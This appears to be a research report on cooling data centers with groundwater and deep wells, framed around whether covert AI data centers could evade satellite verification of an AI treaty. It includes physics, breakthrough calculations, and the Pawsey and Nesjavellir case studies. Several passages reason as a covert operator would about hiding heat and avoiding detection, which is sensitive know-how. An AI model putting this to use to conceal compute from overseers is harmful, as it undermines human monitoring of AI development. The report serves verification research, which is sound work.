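# Putting data center waste heat into aquifers and deep injection wells

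## How water carries heat into the ground

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which its operator has to remove for as long as the computers run. Most operators release the heat to the air through chillers, cooling towers or large outdoor radiators. A few instead pump up cool groundwater, warm it in a heat exchanger and return it to the ground through another well. Engineers call this open-loop groundwater cooling, and it needs no outdoor fans or towers.

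Proposals for an international agreement limiting AI development depend on finding undeclared data centers. Satellite searches identify data centers largely by their cooling equipment, so one without any might escape notice. Nobody has publicly documented a covert data center cooled with groundwater, so the evidence has to come from fairly simple physics and from openly operated systems that put heat or large volumes of water underground. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged underwater data centers a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground or disguised sites on land.

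### What cooling equipment gives away

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centers and explains in detail how it finds them. Its staff usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or their own earlier work. They then buy or commission satellite images and look for three features that warehouses and factories rarely have together: cooling equipment (rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof), a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

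Epoch AI also estimates a site's size from its cooling equipment. Its model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. Multiplying by the number of units, and dividing by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers, gives the computing power in megawatts. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each came to 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Where another estimate was available, Epoch AI's figures have been between 77% and 118% of it.

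Amazon's standard data center building already has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as operators pack more power into each building. Its staff have recognised Amazon sites without relying on fans. After reading a press report that the company was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A covert hall would have neither a press report about it nor a familiar design.

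In research on treaty verification, Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centers may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and suggest that cooling may be the key difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also calls cooling the key feature for halls of about 10 MW and up, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips). An operator who moved the heat underground would therefore remove the best means of estimating a data center's size from above and one of Epoch AI's three marks, leaving the generators and the substation.

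### Aquifers, and three ways to use them

An aquifer is a body of rock, sand or gravel that holds water in its pores and cracks and passes it readily to wells and springs. Permeability is how easily water moves through a material. *Aquifers and Groundwater*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), reports that water moves several metres a day through some permeable materials and a few centimetres a century through others. On average, pore space and permeability decrease with depth because the weight of the overlying rock squeezes the openings shut. There are many exceptions, and a porous sandstone may lie a kilometre down.

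The upper surface of an unconfined aquifer is the water table, which can rise and fall. A confined aquifer lies between layers that water can hardly cross, and its water is under pressure. When a driller breaks through the upper layer, the water rises in the well above the top of the aquifer, as USGS's *What is the difference between a confined and an unconfined aquifer?* explains. Unconfined aquifers usually lie nearer the surface, so they are cheaper to reach, but they are also more closely connected to streams, springs and shallow wells.

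Operators can put heat into such formations in three ways.

- Open-loop groundwater cooling takes water from an aquifer and returns it, warmer, to the same aquifer. The Australian science agency CSIRO designed a system of this kind for a supercomputer in Perth. According to CSIRO's *Groundwater cooling*, wells about 100 m deep supply water at around 21°C, and it goes back at about 30°C. The aquifer loses no water overall.
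- Aquifer thermal energy storage (ATES) keeps warm and cold water in separate parts of an aquifer and reverses the flow with the seasons. The operator cools with the cold store in summer and recharges it in winter. A computing hall makes heat all year, so a balanced store only postpones the disposal. In winter the heat has to go to buildings that can use it, or into the air through outdoor equipment.
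- Deep injection sends water hundreds or thousands of metres down, usually into salty formations below the aquifers that supply drinking water. Geothermal plants return their used water this way, which engineers call reinjection. Other operators use deep wells purely for disposal. They never bring the water back up, so they need a constant supply from somewhere else.

Open-loop cooling is the simplest of the three arrangements for an operator who wants to hide, because it needs neither winter coolers nor an outside source of water. Most of the physics below applies to it directly, and the same equations apply to the other two with different depths and temperatures.

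### How much water a megawatt needs

Water carries heat by being warmer when it leaves than when it arrived. The amount it carries depends on how much water flows and by how many degrees it warms:

power = 4.18 × flow × temperature rise

Here the power is in megawatts of heat (MW), the flow in cubic metres a second, and the temperature rise in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius. The number 4.18 is the volumetric heat capacity of water, the megajoules needed to warm one cubic metre by one kelvin. The temperature rise is always the difference in temperature between the water injected and the water pumped out.

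Removing 1 MW of heat with a temperature rise of 10 K takes a flow of 1 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 0.024 m³ a second, or about 24 litres a second. That is around 2,000 m³ a day. With a rise of 30 K, the flow drops to about 8 litres a second. For a given temperature rise, the flow required is proportional to the heat removed.

Open-loop cooling moves far more water than a cooling tower uses. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article on Nvidia's blog (Parker, 2026), puts a conventional tower system at roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or just under 10,000 m³. An open loop with a temperature rise of 10 K moves about 750,000 m³ per megawatt per year. A tower needs less because it cools by evaporation, and turning a litre of water into vapour absorbs more than fifty times as much heat as warming it by 10 K. The evaporated water is lost to the air. An open loop loses no water but has to inject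 all of it back into the ground, and the aquifer's permeability limits how fast each well can accept it.

### Why the heat falls behind the water

Once underground, the warm water gives up heat to the cooler grains of sand or rock, and its leading edge soon reaches the same temperature as its surroundings. Farther back is a second edge, called the thermal front, behind which the grains have already warmed and the water can stay warm. The thermal front moves more slowly than the water because it has to heat the grains as well as the water in the pores between them.

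The body of warmed water and rock is the thermal plume. If the groundwater has a natural flow, the plume drifts with it, at a speed given by

plume speed = flux × (heat capacity of water ÷ heat capacity of the wet rock)

Both heat capacities are per cubic metre. Gebhardt, Zech and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Thermal Retardation in Aquifers of Heterogeneous Hydraulic Conductivity*, use 4.18 MJ/m³K for water and 2.79 MJ/m³K for wet sand that is one-quarter pores by volume. The flux is the volume of water that crosses each square metre of the aquifer in a day, so its unit is metres a day. It equals the aquifer's hydraulic conductivity (its permeability expressed for water) multiplied by the slope of the water level.

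If the flux is 0.25 m a day and the wet rock has 0.6 times the heat capacity of water, the plume moves 0.25 ÷ 0.6 = 0.42 m a day, or roughly 150 m a year. With the values for wet sand just given, it moves about 137 m a year.

Heat can move faster than the flux and still lag behind the water, because the flux averages the flow over the whole cross-section, including the solid grains, while the water moves only through the pores. If pores make up a quarter of the volume, a flux of 0.25 m a day means that the water travels 1 m a day, or 365 m a year. The heat travels 2.67 times more slowly than the water, at about 0.37 m a day.

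A flux of 0.25 m a day is fast. It requires a hydraulic conductivity of 100 m a day, which is typical of gravel, where the water level falls 2.5 m per kilometre. Gebhardt and colleagues' main simulation, in clean sand, has a flux about fifty times smaller, and by the same formula a plume there would drift just under 3 m a year. The choice of aquifer therefore determines whether the heat stays under the site for decades or passes beneath neighbouring properties within a few years.

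Real aquifers are also uneven, so the formula for the speed of heat can mislead early on. Gebhardt and colleagues modelled an aquifer 1,700 m long, with a heat source held 20 K above the natural temperature, and tested 100 random patterns of permeability for each set of conditions. Heat moved at the formula's speed in a uniform aquifer, but in an uneven one it initially ran ahead along the more permeable zones, while the tighter zones warmed late. In one strongly uneven example, the plume grew almost twice as long as in the uniform case. Later, the centre of the plume slowed to less than the predicted speed. A monitoring well in a permeable streak could therefore detect warming well before the formula predicts, while a well a short distance to the side could miss it.

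Moving water carries heat away from a site. Conduction, the spread of heat through material without flow, carries much less heat over long distances. Lippmann and Tsang, in *Ground Water Use for Cooling*, considered a cylinder of rock 30 m in radius kept hot for a century and found that conduction alone would produce no temperature change 500 m away.

### When the heat comes back

Injected heat may affect an operator's own production well before it affects any neighbour. The simplest open-loop system is a doublet, which has one production well and one injection well. Pumping from one and injecting into the other creates a flow between them, in addition to any natural flow, that carries the thermal plume toward the production well. Thermal breakthrough occurs when the heat reaches that well and the cooling water starts to warm. Di Dato et al. (2021) call this return of heat a major design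 issue for open-loop systems, and note that designers have mostly assumed uniform aquifers when addressing it.

Without any regional flow, the breakthrough time of a doublet is

t = (π/3) × (C_aquifer ÷ C_water) × (H × D² ÷ Q)

where

- t is the time from the start of injection to thermal breakthrough;
- C_aquifer is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of the aquifer, rock and water together;
- C_water is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of water;
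- H is the thickness of the aquifer;
- D is the distance between the two wells;
- Q is the flow, in the same units of length and time as the rest.

The formula comes from following the fastest path, the straight line between the wells. Water leaves the injection well quickly, slows as it spreads out, and speeds up again as it converges on the production well. Its flux at a distance x from the injection well is QD ÷ (2πHx(D − x)). The result above, including the π/3, comes from dividing the length of each small step along the path by the speed of the thermal front there, then adding up the times.

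For an aquifer 20 m thick, with wells 500 m apart, a flow of 30 litres a second and a heat-capacity ratio of 0.6, the sum is

t = 1.047 × 0.6 × (20 × 500² ÷ 0.03) ≈ 105 million seconds

or about 3.3 years. The injected water itself, in a rock with a fifth of its volume in pores, would arrive after only 1.1 years, but at the natural temperature of the ground. The flow in this example carries about 1.25 MW at a rise of 10 K and 3.8 MW at 30 K.

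The time increases with the square of the distance between the wells, so spacing affects it more than anything else an operator can change. Doubling the spacing quadruples the time. Getting ten years from the same aquifer and flow would require wells about 870 m apart, a pipeline between them, and land or access rights at both ends.

Lippmann and Tsang applied the same formula to power stations around 1980. They assumed an aquifer 50 m thick and a flow of 10,000 m³ a day (about 116 litres a second). The porosity and heat capacities they chose give a ratio of 0.6. They calculated that the heat would come back after 2.15 years with wells 500 m apart, and after 8.6 years with wells 1,000 m apart. They called this short compared with the 30-year life of a power station, but thought that larger patterns of wells deserved field tests. A covert computing project could be much shorter-lived, so a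 few years of cool water might be enough.

Breakthrough is also gradual, because water that leaves the injection well sideways follows a long curve to the production well. Under the formula's assumptions, the path that starts at a right angle to the straight one takes three times as long. Half of the water in the production well comes through warmed ground only after that time, which is about ten years in the 3.3-year example.

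The formula omits conduction into the layers above and below the aquifer, which delays breakthrough. In 3.3 years heat spreads roughly 8 m into rock with the thermal properties of wet sand, a noticeable loss for an aquifer only 20 m thick. Other omissions are more dangerous for the operator because they can make heat return sooner than the formula predicts. In fractured rock, water may flow through a few open cracks and touch little of the solid material, so the heat can return much sooner. In coarse gravel, water can move too fast for the stones to warm fully. Hot water is also lighter than cold water and flows more easily (its viscosity at 45°C is about half that at 12°C), so it tends to spread along the top of the aquifer.

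The calculation also leaves out regional groundwater flow, which can speed up or delay breakthrough. Lippmann and Tsang calculated the effect of a natural flow of 100 m a year on the 500 m doublet. Breakthrough comes after 1.84 years instead of 2.15 if the groundwater moves from the injection well toward the production well, and after 2.6 years if it moves the opposite way. Flow across the line between the wells makes almost no difference. They expected natural speeds under 10 m a year in most confined porous aquifers, where the effect would be small.

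With a single doublet, a strong enough groundwater flow away from the production well prevents breakthrough. For the 20 m aquifer in the example, the required flux is about 0.17 m a day, which the fast aquifer described earlier exceeds at 0.25 m a day. An operator there could put the injection well downstream and draw cool water indefinitely, but the heat plume would leave the site at roughly 150 m a year and move toward any wells, streams or springs in that direction. In a slow aquifer, the heat stays under the site and returns to the operator's own wells.

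### What warm-water chips change

In practice, the computers set the upper limit on the temperature rise, which this report has so far treated as a free choice between 10 K and 30 K. Recent designs have raised that limit a good deal.

Groundwater passes through one side of a heat exchanger and a closed coolant loop passes through the other, so the groundwater never touches the chips. The groundwater must arrive slightly cooler than the coolant supplied to the computers, and it can warm at most to slightly below the temperature of the coolant returning from them. If the computers can run on warmer coolant, each litre of groundwater can therefore pick up more heat.

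Nvidia's Rubin generation can take coolant at up to 45°C, and the liquid leaves the chips at roughly 55°C, according to Parker. Every chip and networking component is liquid-cooled and the system has no fans, so no part needs the colder water or chiller that air cooling would require. Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the water going in is the same temperature as for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. Nvidia wants to let operators replace mechanical chillers with dry coolers, which are large radiators outside the building that would still be visible from above. If summer air can cool this coolant, groundwater can do so easily.

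If the ground is at 15°C, groundwater could go in at 15°C and come out at 45°C, gaining 30 K and staying 10 K cooler than the returning coolant, which is at 55°C. Groundwater gains much less heat from a hall built for colder supply water. Industry guidelines classify liquid-cooled equipment by the warmest supply water it accepts, and Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* lists the classes from W17, for 17°C, up to W45 and beyond. If the coolant in a W17 hall also warms by 10 K, it returns at 27°C, and groundwater at 15°C can gain barely 10 K from it.

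A larger temperature rise reduces the flow needed to carry a given amount of heat, which also delays thermal breakthrough. The table applies the formulas above to 1 MW of heat in an aquifer 20 m thick, with a heat-capacity ratio of 0.6 and wells 500 m apart.

| Temperature rise | Flow needed | Radius of warmed ground after one year | Thermal breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 K | 24 litres a second | about 140 m | 4.2 years |
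| 20 K | 12 litres a second | about 100 m | 8.3 years |
| 30 K | 8 litres a second | about 80 m | 12.5 years |

The radius assumes that the warm zone spreads evenly and does not drift. The total heat is the same in every row. A larger temperature rise concentrates this heat in a smaller volume, so fewer wells or springs lie within reach of the plume, but those that do would warm by more. Hotter water also makes some dissolved minerals more likely to settle out and clog the injection well. Lippmann and Tsang's calculations leave out chemistry, which an operator injecting at 45°C would need to account for.

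Chips that can be cooled with warm water could keep running after breakthrough. If the production well slowly warmed from 15°C to 40°C, its water could still cool a loop that supplies the chips at 45°C. But the groundwater could then leave at no more than about 50°C, so it would warm by only 10 K, and the operator would have to pump three times as much to remove the same heat. The extra flow would also carry more heat back to the production well.

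Water from a deep well can cool a data center only if it is colder than the coolant. Geothermal wells 1,450 to 2,000 m deep in the Paris Basin produce water at 56 to 80°C, which is hotter than the coolant leaving Nvidia's chips. Such a formation can take in waste heat, but its water cannot cool the hall. The operator would need a second, cooler source, such as a shallow aquifer, a river or the sea, and would have to draw on it for as long as the computers ran.

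## The Pawsey supercomputer in Perth, cooled with groundwater

The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Perth, Western Australia, runs computers for radio astronomy and other research. Since November 2013 it has sent heat from them into the aquifer beneath the building. Among openly operated sites, it is the closest precedent for a computing hall that puts its heat into groundwater, but CSIRO planned the cooling system for only 2.4 MW, enough for about 2,400 H100-equivalents.

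### The wells and the aquifer

The wells draw on the Mullaloo aquifer, which is sandstone in a buried river channel. Most descriptions put the wells at about 100 m deep, although Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *The Pawsey Centre* gives the aquifer's depth as 140 m. Douglas, Trefry and colleagues (2015), in *Potential biogeochemical impacts of heat rejection in the Mullaloo aquifer, Western Australia*, placed the aquifer between 43 and 130 m below ground at one test borehole. Its natural temperature there was 20.3 to 20.7°C from top to bottom, and steady all year. A few metres of clay separate the sandstone from a shallow aquifer in loose sand above.

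According to CSIRO's *The science*, the warmed water goes back into the Mullaloo aquifer slightly downstream. Douglas and colleagues calculated that removing 2.4 MW of heat would take 115 litres of water a second if the water warmed by 5 K, or 57.5 litres a second if it warmed by 10 K. The planners chose the larger rise. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre says the system also has separate wells for injecting cold water, and the simulations below show why.

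Groundwater at this temperature suited the computers of the time almost exactly. The project scientist, Klaus Regenauer-Lieb, said in the interview *Supercomputer cools off with groundwater* (Gartner, 2013) that the machine needed water at 20°C and would return it at 30°C. Each rack gave off 63 kW, too much for air cooling. Even a few degrees of warming in the aquifer would have made the water too warm for the machine.

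CSIRO lists low noise and low visual impact among the advantages of groundwater cooling, but Pawsey kept its cooling towers as a backup. According to *Environment*, a page from iVEC, the centre's former operator, the architects designed the building around ordinary towers, and CSIRO developed the groundwater system as an addition. An analyst studying the site from above could therefore still have found cooling equipment, and Pawsey is not evidence that a computing centre can run for years on groundwater alone.

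The government granted A$21.8 million for geothermal work at the site. The grant also covered a planned well 3 km deep, which would have used hot water to drive a chiller, so the shallow system cost less than the full amount.

### What the simulations predicted

CSIRO researchers published simulations of the system in 2015. They tested heat loads of 0.5 and 2.5 MW, with different pumping rates, injection temperatures and assumptions about the aquifer. At 2.5 MW, the simulated thermal breakthrough came after 2.7 to 4.3 years, but Pawsey has probably never run the system at that load for long.

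The thermal plume spread through the Mullaloo aquifer and into the shallow one above it. Douglas and colleagues had expected the clay between the aquifers to keep most of the heat below, with little effect on people using shallow groundwater. But conduction alone carries heat through a few metres of clay within a few years, and the pumping tests showed that the clay also lets some water through.

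In the simulations, up to ten existing wells warmed by 0.1 K or more, and the worst affected warmed by 6 K. The researchers considered these effects small, and CSIRO told the public to expect negligible impacts on the neighbouring environment. That may be fair for drinking or watering a garden, but 6 K is a very large signal for someone trying to detect a hidden heat source.

The cold-water wells sit between the warm injection wells and the production wells and act as a shield. The operator pumps up extra groundwater and returns it through them, still cool. In the simulations, breakthrough happened earlier with the shield, but the production water then warmed more slowly, and the shielded system did better after about five years of pumping.

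The extra water probably explains both effects. The production wells have to pump more in total, so they draw groundwater through the aquifer faster. The first heat reaches them sooner by curving around the cool zone, but by then some of the water they pump is shielding water, which dilutes the heat. A covert operator who expected to run for three or four years would do better without a shield and would have fewer wells to drill.

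The researchers also compared two ways to keep the computers cool after breakthrough. If the production water has warmed by 3 K and the operator changes neither the flow nor the injection temperature, the water warms by only 7 K as it cools the computers, down from 10 K, and 57.5 litres a second removes 1.7 MW instead of 2.4 MW. To restore the 2.4 MW, the operator can pump 82 litres a second or inject water 3 K hotter.

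In the simulations, injecting hotter water worked better than pumping faster. Faster pumping brings the heat back sooner, which requires still more pumping. Hotter injection keeps the flow rate the same, although the water that eventually returns will be warmer. It requires computers that can run on warmer coolant, so recent chips make it easier.

### Chemistry, microbes and clogging

Warming an aquifer can dissolve some minerals, make others settle out, and make microbes grow faster. Douglas and colleagues studied these effects before the system started. They took water samples from nine depths, analysed sand and rock from the test borehole, and calculated how the minerals would behave between 20 and 50°C.

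The aquifer tolerated warming well. Its rock was 90% to more than 99% quartz, which dissolves extremely slowly. Over the whole 30 K range, the water became only slightly more acidic, from about pH 6.75 to 6.65. Calcite, which forms the scale in kettles, becomes less soluble as water warms, but the groundwater held less than a tenth of the amount needed for it to start settling out. Douglas and colleagues concluded that warming the aquifer by 10 K would have few if any harmful effects.

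The same calculation gives some support to injecting at 45°C, as an operator with chips cooled by warm water might want to do, but only for groundwater of this kind. In an aquifer with hard water, the calcite might well settle in the injection well. The calculation also covers only the end state of the reactions, not their speed.

Air posed a greater danger than heat. The deepest samples contained arsenic and pyrite, an iron sulphide. Oxygen breaks down pyrite, which makes the water acidic and can release the arsenic. Oxygen can also turn dissolved iron into rust-like particles that block a well. The designers therefore kept the groundwater in sealed pipes, and Douglas and colleagues recommended placing the wells far above the pyrite layers.

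Clogging remained possible even without air. Microbes feed on dissolved organic carbon, which the deep-well guideline used by Douglas and colleagues limits to 2 milligrams per litre. Their samples contained from under 1 to 34 milligrams per litre. Total dissolved salts were 300 to 380 milligrams per litre, above the guideline's limit of 150. Douglas and colleagues judged the tendency to biological clogging slight in the deepest water and notable or strong in the shallowest. They expected microbe numbers to stay roughly stable if nothing new, especially oxygen, entered the system.

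The usual treatment for a clogging well is to pump it backwards and surge it, which means forcing water back and forth through its screen. The guideline recommends surging a deep well once a month if it has a slight tendency to clog and once a week if the tendency is notable. A covert operator would have to do this work beside the hall and dispose of the dirty water that came up. With a second set of injection wells, one set could stay in use while workers cleaned the other.

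### The licence and the monitoring programme

CSIRO needed technical studies and state approval before it could operate the wells. The consulting firm Rockwater assessed the site in stages, ran pumping tests in 2011 and later wrote an operating strategy for the groundwater licence. The state's Department of Water assessed and approved the plan. By the time CSIRO first injected warm water, several organisations had documents describing the wells and the purpose of the project.

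Douglas and colleagues set out a monitoring programme with 15 probes in the production, injection and monitoring wells and in the sealed pipes. Each probe would measure temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen and other properties of the water at least once an hour. Staff would also take samples to count and identify microbes, and would look for the small animals that live in groundwater.

A team had to investigate if the injected water was more than 10 K above its normal temperature or a monitoring well had warmed by more than 2 K. At 12 K or 4 K, the operator had to shut the system down at once and switch to the cooling towers. The 12 K limit would have ruled out the better remedy after breakthrough, which in the example above injects water at 13 K over its natural temperature. The 6 K of warming at the neighbour's well in the simulations would also have forced a shutdown if it had occurred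 at a monitoring well.

A covert operator would have no regulator and could ignore such limits, but would still need most of the same instruments, and probably a few monitoring wells to put them in. The probes also show when heat is moving toward the production wells or when an injection well is starting to clog.

### What happened in operation

After almost a year, *Using groundwater to cool a supercomputer* (2014) reported that the water was going back 8 to 9 K warmer than it came up. The system had saved a little over 2.8 million litres of tap water compared with cooling towers. CSIRO's Grant Douglas said that the aquifer's water quality had not changed significantly and that staff were sampling several wells every month. CSIRO's *Groundwater Cooling Project* page carried a live count of the water saved.

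The savings also give a rough estimate of the heat that went into the ground, a figure CSIRO seems never to have published. iVEC expected the system to save 38.5 million litres a year. If that assumed the full 2.4 MW, each megawatt would save about 16 million litres a year, which means the system carried only about 0.2 MW in its first year. Parker's lower figure for water use in towers, just under 10 million litres per megawatt, gives about 0.3 MW. The flow would have been between 5 and 9 litres a second, far below the planned 57.5.

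The load seems to have grown since. CSIRO (2022) reported savings of about 7 million litres of water a year, and in Scientific Computing World's *Sustainable supercomputing for a greener future*, Pawsey's director, Mark Stickells, put the total at about 70 million litres over almost ten years. From either figure, the average load would be 0.4 to 0.7 MW. But both are close to CSIRO's early forecast of 14.5 million litres in the first two years, so they may come from that forecast rather than from meter readings.

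Stickells also wrote that the centre's electricity demand was approaching 2 MW, half of what the site could supply. If the water savings figures are right, most of the resulting heat was leaving by another route, presumably the cooling towers. If the figures are out of date, the aquifer may now be receiving much more than 0.7 MW.

CSIRO confirmed in 2022 that the groundwater system cools Pawsey's current supercomputer, Setonix. Pawsey installed Setonix in two stages from 2021, with direct liquid cooling throughout. During the first stage of installation, Stickells described nearly seven years of groundwater cooling and a significantly lower cooling bill. A 120 kW solar array generates enough electricity over time to offset what the pumps use. Solar panels average perhaps a fifth of their rated output, so the pumps probably use around 25 kW, a small fraction of a computing hall's electricity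 demand.

On 24 November 2025 the centre lost part of its cooling, and Setonix's computing nodes powered off. According to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Cooling Event* (2025), contractors restored the cooling within about an hour, and the machine was stable by the next morning. The notice does not mention the wells, so the fault may have been anywhere in the building.

CSIRO and Pawsey do not appear to have published temperatures from the monitoring wells, the date of any thermal breakthrough, or a record of clogging. The injection wells probably did not fail badly, since the system has been in use for more than a decade, but such low flows put little strain on them.

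The low load also means that nobody has tested the forecast of breakthrough in 2.7 to 4.3 years. At 0.5 MW, the breakthrough formula predicts that the heat would take five times as long to return, about 14 to 21 years. It might never return, because the groundwater's natural flow could carry it away faster than the pumping draws it back. Douglas and colleagues estimated that the groundwater naturally flows west at a flux of 0.06 m a day. If the wells are 200 m apart, pumping for 0.5 MW would pull the water back at only about 0.04 m a day where its pull is weakest.

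One developer hoped to use the method on a much larger scale. iTnews' *GreenSquareDC signs Multiplex for data centre build* reported plans for a 96 MW data center elsewhere in Perth, with a groundwater loop similar to Pawsey's. At 96 MW and a temperature rise of 10 K, such a loop would move about 72 million m³ of water a year. Douglas and colleagues estimated that the whole Mullaloo aquifer holds about 125 million m³, so the loop would pump that volume in less than two years.

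### What a neighbour with a thermometer could have inferred

Homes begin about 200 m downstream of Pawsey, and many shallow wells serve the area. A resident there who had never heard of the project could measure the temperature of their well water every month.

Little would have been visible for the first few years. At the estimated natural flow, the plume drifts about 37 m a year, so it would need more than five years to cover 200 m. Injection also pushes the warm water outwards. At the full 2.4 MW, the warmed zone would have grown to a radius of about 105 m after one year and 235 m after five, even without drift. At 0.45 MW, it would have taken ten years to reach a radius of 145 m. The slope of the water level is very uncertain, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

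Whether a resident would notice the warming depends as much on the depth of their well as on its distance. Seasons and rain change the temperature of the top 30 m of ground, so someone with a well in the shallow aquifer would need several years of readings to recognise a steady warming of 0.5 K, and would never notice 0.1 K. Water in the Mullaloo aquifer stays between 20.3 and 20.7°C all year, so a reading of 22°C would be unusual. The 27°C of the worst simulated case would be obvious even without earlier readings.

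A resident who found such water could reasonably conclude that someone was putting heat into the ground nearby. Temperature readings from a few more wells would show the direction of the source, because the water gets warmer closer to it.

They would also give a minimum for the heat source's power. If the full 87 m thickness of the aquifer had warmed by an average of 5 K within 100 m of some point, that part would hold about 38 million megajoules of extra heat. A 0.24 MW source would take five years to supply that much. The true source would have to be stronger, since some heat would have escaped into the layers above and below.

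The neighbour could not have told from the thermometer that the heat came from computers. CSIRO hoped that hospitals and factories would adopt the same method, and their warm water would look much the same. Unlike an air-conditioned building, a computing hall produces heat all winter, but the plume moves only a few tens of metres a year, so warm and cool seasons blur together before they reach a well 200 m away. To find the source, the neighbour would have had to walk upstream and look for a building with wells and a large electricity supply.

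## Nesjavellir in Iceland, where waste heat reached the springs

CSIRO and Pawsey have published little about what their heat did underground. Researchers know much more about Nesjavellir, a geothermal power plant about 25 km east of Reykjavik, which has put a few hundred times as much heat into shallow groundwater. The rock there is young, cracked lava, and some of the heat has come out in springs on the shore of Lake Thingvallavatn, about 6 km from the plant.

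### How the plant gets rid of its hot water

Wells at Nesjavellir bring up steam and hot water from a volcanic area called Hengill. The plant can generate 120 MW of electricity and supply 290 MW of heat to homes in and around Reykjavik. Pumps at Grámelur, beside the lake, extract up to about 2,000 litres of groundwater a second at 5 to 7°C. The plant first uses this cold water to condense the steam from its turbines, then heats it to 87°C and pipes it to the capital.

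In summer, households need less heat but the turbines keep running, so the plant has to discard much of the water it heats. According to Reykjavik Energy, which owns the plant, most of the summer discharge is heated fresh groundwater. The rest comes from the geothermal wells, as condensed steam and the brine left after the plant separates out the steam.

At first the plant released its waste water into a nearby stream, which forms a shallow pond and then falls into a crack in the lava. From 1999 it also used wells about 25 m deep and others 400 to 800 m deep (Malmquist 2015, *Jarðvarmavirkjanir og áhrif á lífríki og vatnsgæði*).

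*Ecological risk assessment of Nesjavellir co-generation plant wastewater disposal on Lake Thingvallavatn* (Wetang'ula and Snorrason, 2003) lists the flows and temperatures after the plant increased its electricity generation by half in 2001. The table shows the heat they carry, calculated from the middle of each range and the temperature rise above 6°C, the temperature of the water at Grámelur.

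| Waste water | Flow, litres a second | Temperature | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated cooling water | 737–756 | 58–65°C | about 170 MW |
| Condensed steam | 109–170 | 57–66°C | about 32 MW |
| Brine | 11–33 | 80–100°C | about 8 MW |

The total is about 210 MW, but the paper's summary gives the cooling water temperature as 42°C, which would reduce the total to about 150 MW. The flow of cooling water sometimes rose to almost 1,450 litres a second, and the plant then released between 260 and 370 MW. All these figures predate the last turbine, which started in 2005, and most of the attempts to reduce the discharge.

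An average of 150 to 210 MW is roughly the heat given off by 150,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. The plant could dispose of it with only about 900 litres of water a second because the water was about 55 K above its natural temperature. Chips cooled with warm water allow a rise of about 30 K, at which the same flow would carry about 115 MW.

The stream, which flows across open ground, carries a small part of the heat. Malmquist gives its flow as 100 to 150 litres a second at 25 to 32°C where it disappears into the lava, which comes to between 8 and 16 MW. A data center hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents would produce about as much heat.

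### Twenty years of warming

Reykjavik Energy and the research institute Iceland GeoSurvey have measured temperatures in about a dozen shallow wells between the plant and the lake, and in the springs along the shore. The records for three springs go back to 1983, seven years before the plant opened. Malmquist dates the first noticeable effect to around 1995. A much larger effect followed in 1998, when the plant began to generate electricity and had far more cooling water to dispose of.

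Between 1998 and 2018 the groundwater in the affected area warmed by 10 to 25°C, and one well reached 35°C. Wetang'ula and Snorrason reported that a few years of electricity generation had warmed the shoreline springs at Varmagjá from 13 to 21°C and those at nearby Eldvík from 13 to 18°C. Malmquist reported that by 2015 the water in Varmagjá was up to 33°C and about 2 km of shoreline was affected. Readings along the water's edge that October ranged from 7.6 to 27.2°C.

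The groundwater responded quickly to changes at the plant. Between measurements of four of the wells in 2000 and autumn 2001, the core of the warm zone grew hotter and its edges spread, although the enlarged plant had been running for less than a year. Some groundwater temperatures also rise and fall by around 10°C within a year, peaking in summer, when the plant discharges most.

Unlike a neighbor of Pawsey, someone reading a thermometer at Eldvík can tell roughly when the plant is discharging waste heat. A data center in such rock would probably warm the springs steadily, without the summer peak, and expanding it or shutting it down would change their temperature.

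In the early years, the warm water stayed in a thin layer at the top of the groundwater. In one well about a kilometre from Grámelur, the temperature fell from 16°C at a depth of 15 m to 8°C at 30 m, so anyone sampling only the bottom of that well would have missed the warming. After deeper injection began in 2004, technicians also found warm water between 60 and 160 m down in another well.

### Following the water with dye

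Engineers had a good idea of where the waste water would come out before the plant opened. Wetang’ula and Snorrason report that in 1986 and 1987 consultants put a fluorescent dye into the ground where the stream disappears and found it in springs on the lake shore. The dye stayed within a fairly narrow strip, and most of the flow went towards Varmagjá.

Reykjavik Energy ran a larger test from November 2018 to September 2019. Its staff put 100 kg of 2,7-NDS, a tracer that is easy to detect at very low concentrations, into one of the deeper injection wells, where water was flowing in at an average of 115 litres a second. The tracer appeared in four monitoring wells after about 30 days, and in another well and the springs after 70 to 80 days. There may have been a third arrival after 150 days.

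Sources give different distances from the disposal area to the shore, ranging from 3.8 to 6 km. Water that covers this distance in 75 days moves 50 to 80 m a day, compared with about 1 m a day in the fast gravel aquifer described earlier.

Heat travels more slowly than the tracer. If it were slowed by the same factor as in wet sand, about 2.7, it would take about 200 days to reach the lake, though it may arrive sooner in cracked rock.

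Reykjavik Energy's *Research and development projects to meet injection demands at Hellisheidi* confirms that water from some of the deeper wells, which are 300 to 600 m deep, still reaches the groundwater and the springs by the lake. A layer of nearly impermeable rock lies about 500 m down, between the cold groundwater and the hot geothermal reservoir. Water that enters the ground above this layer stays in the groundwater that feeds the lake.

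### Why the flow is so fast

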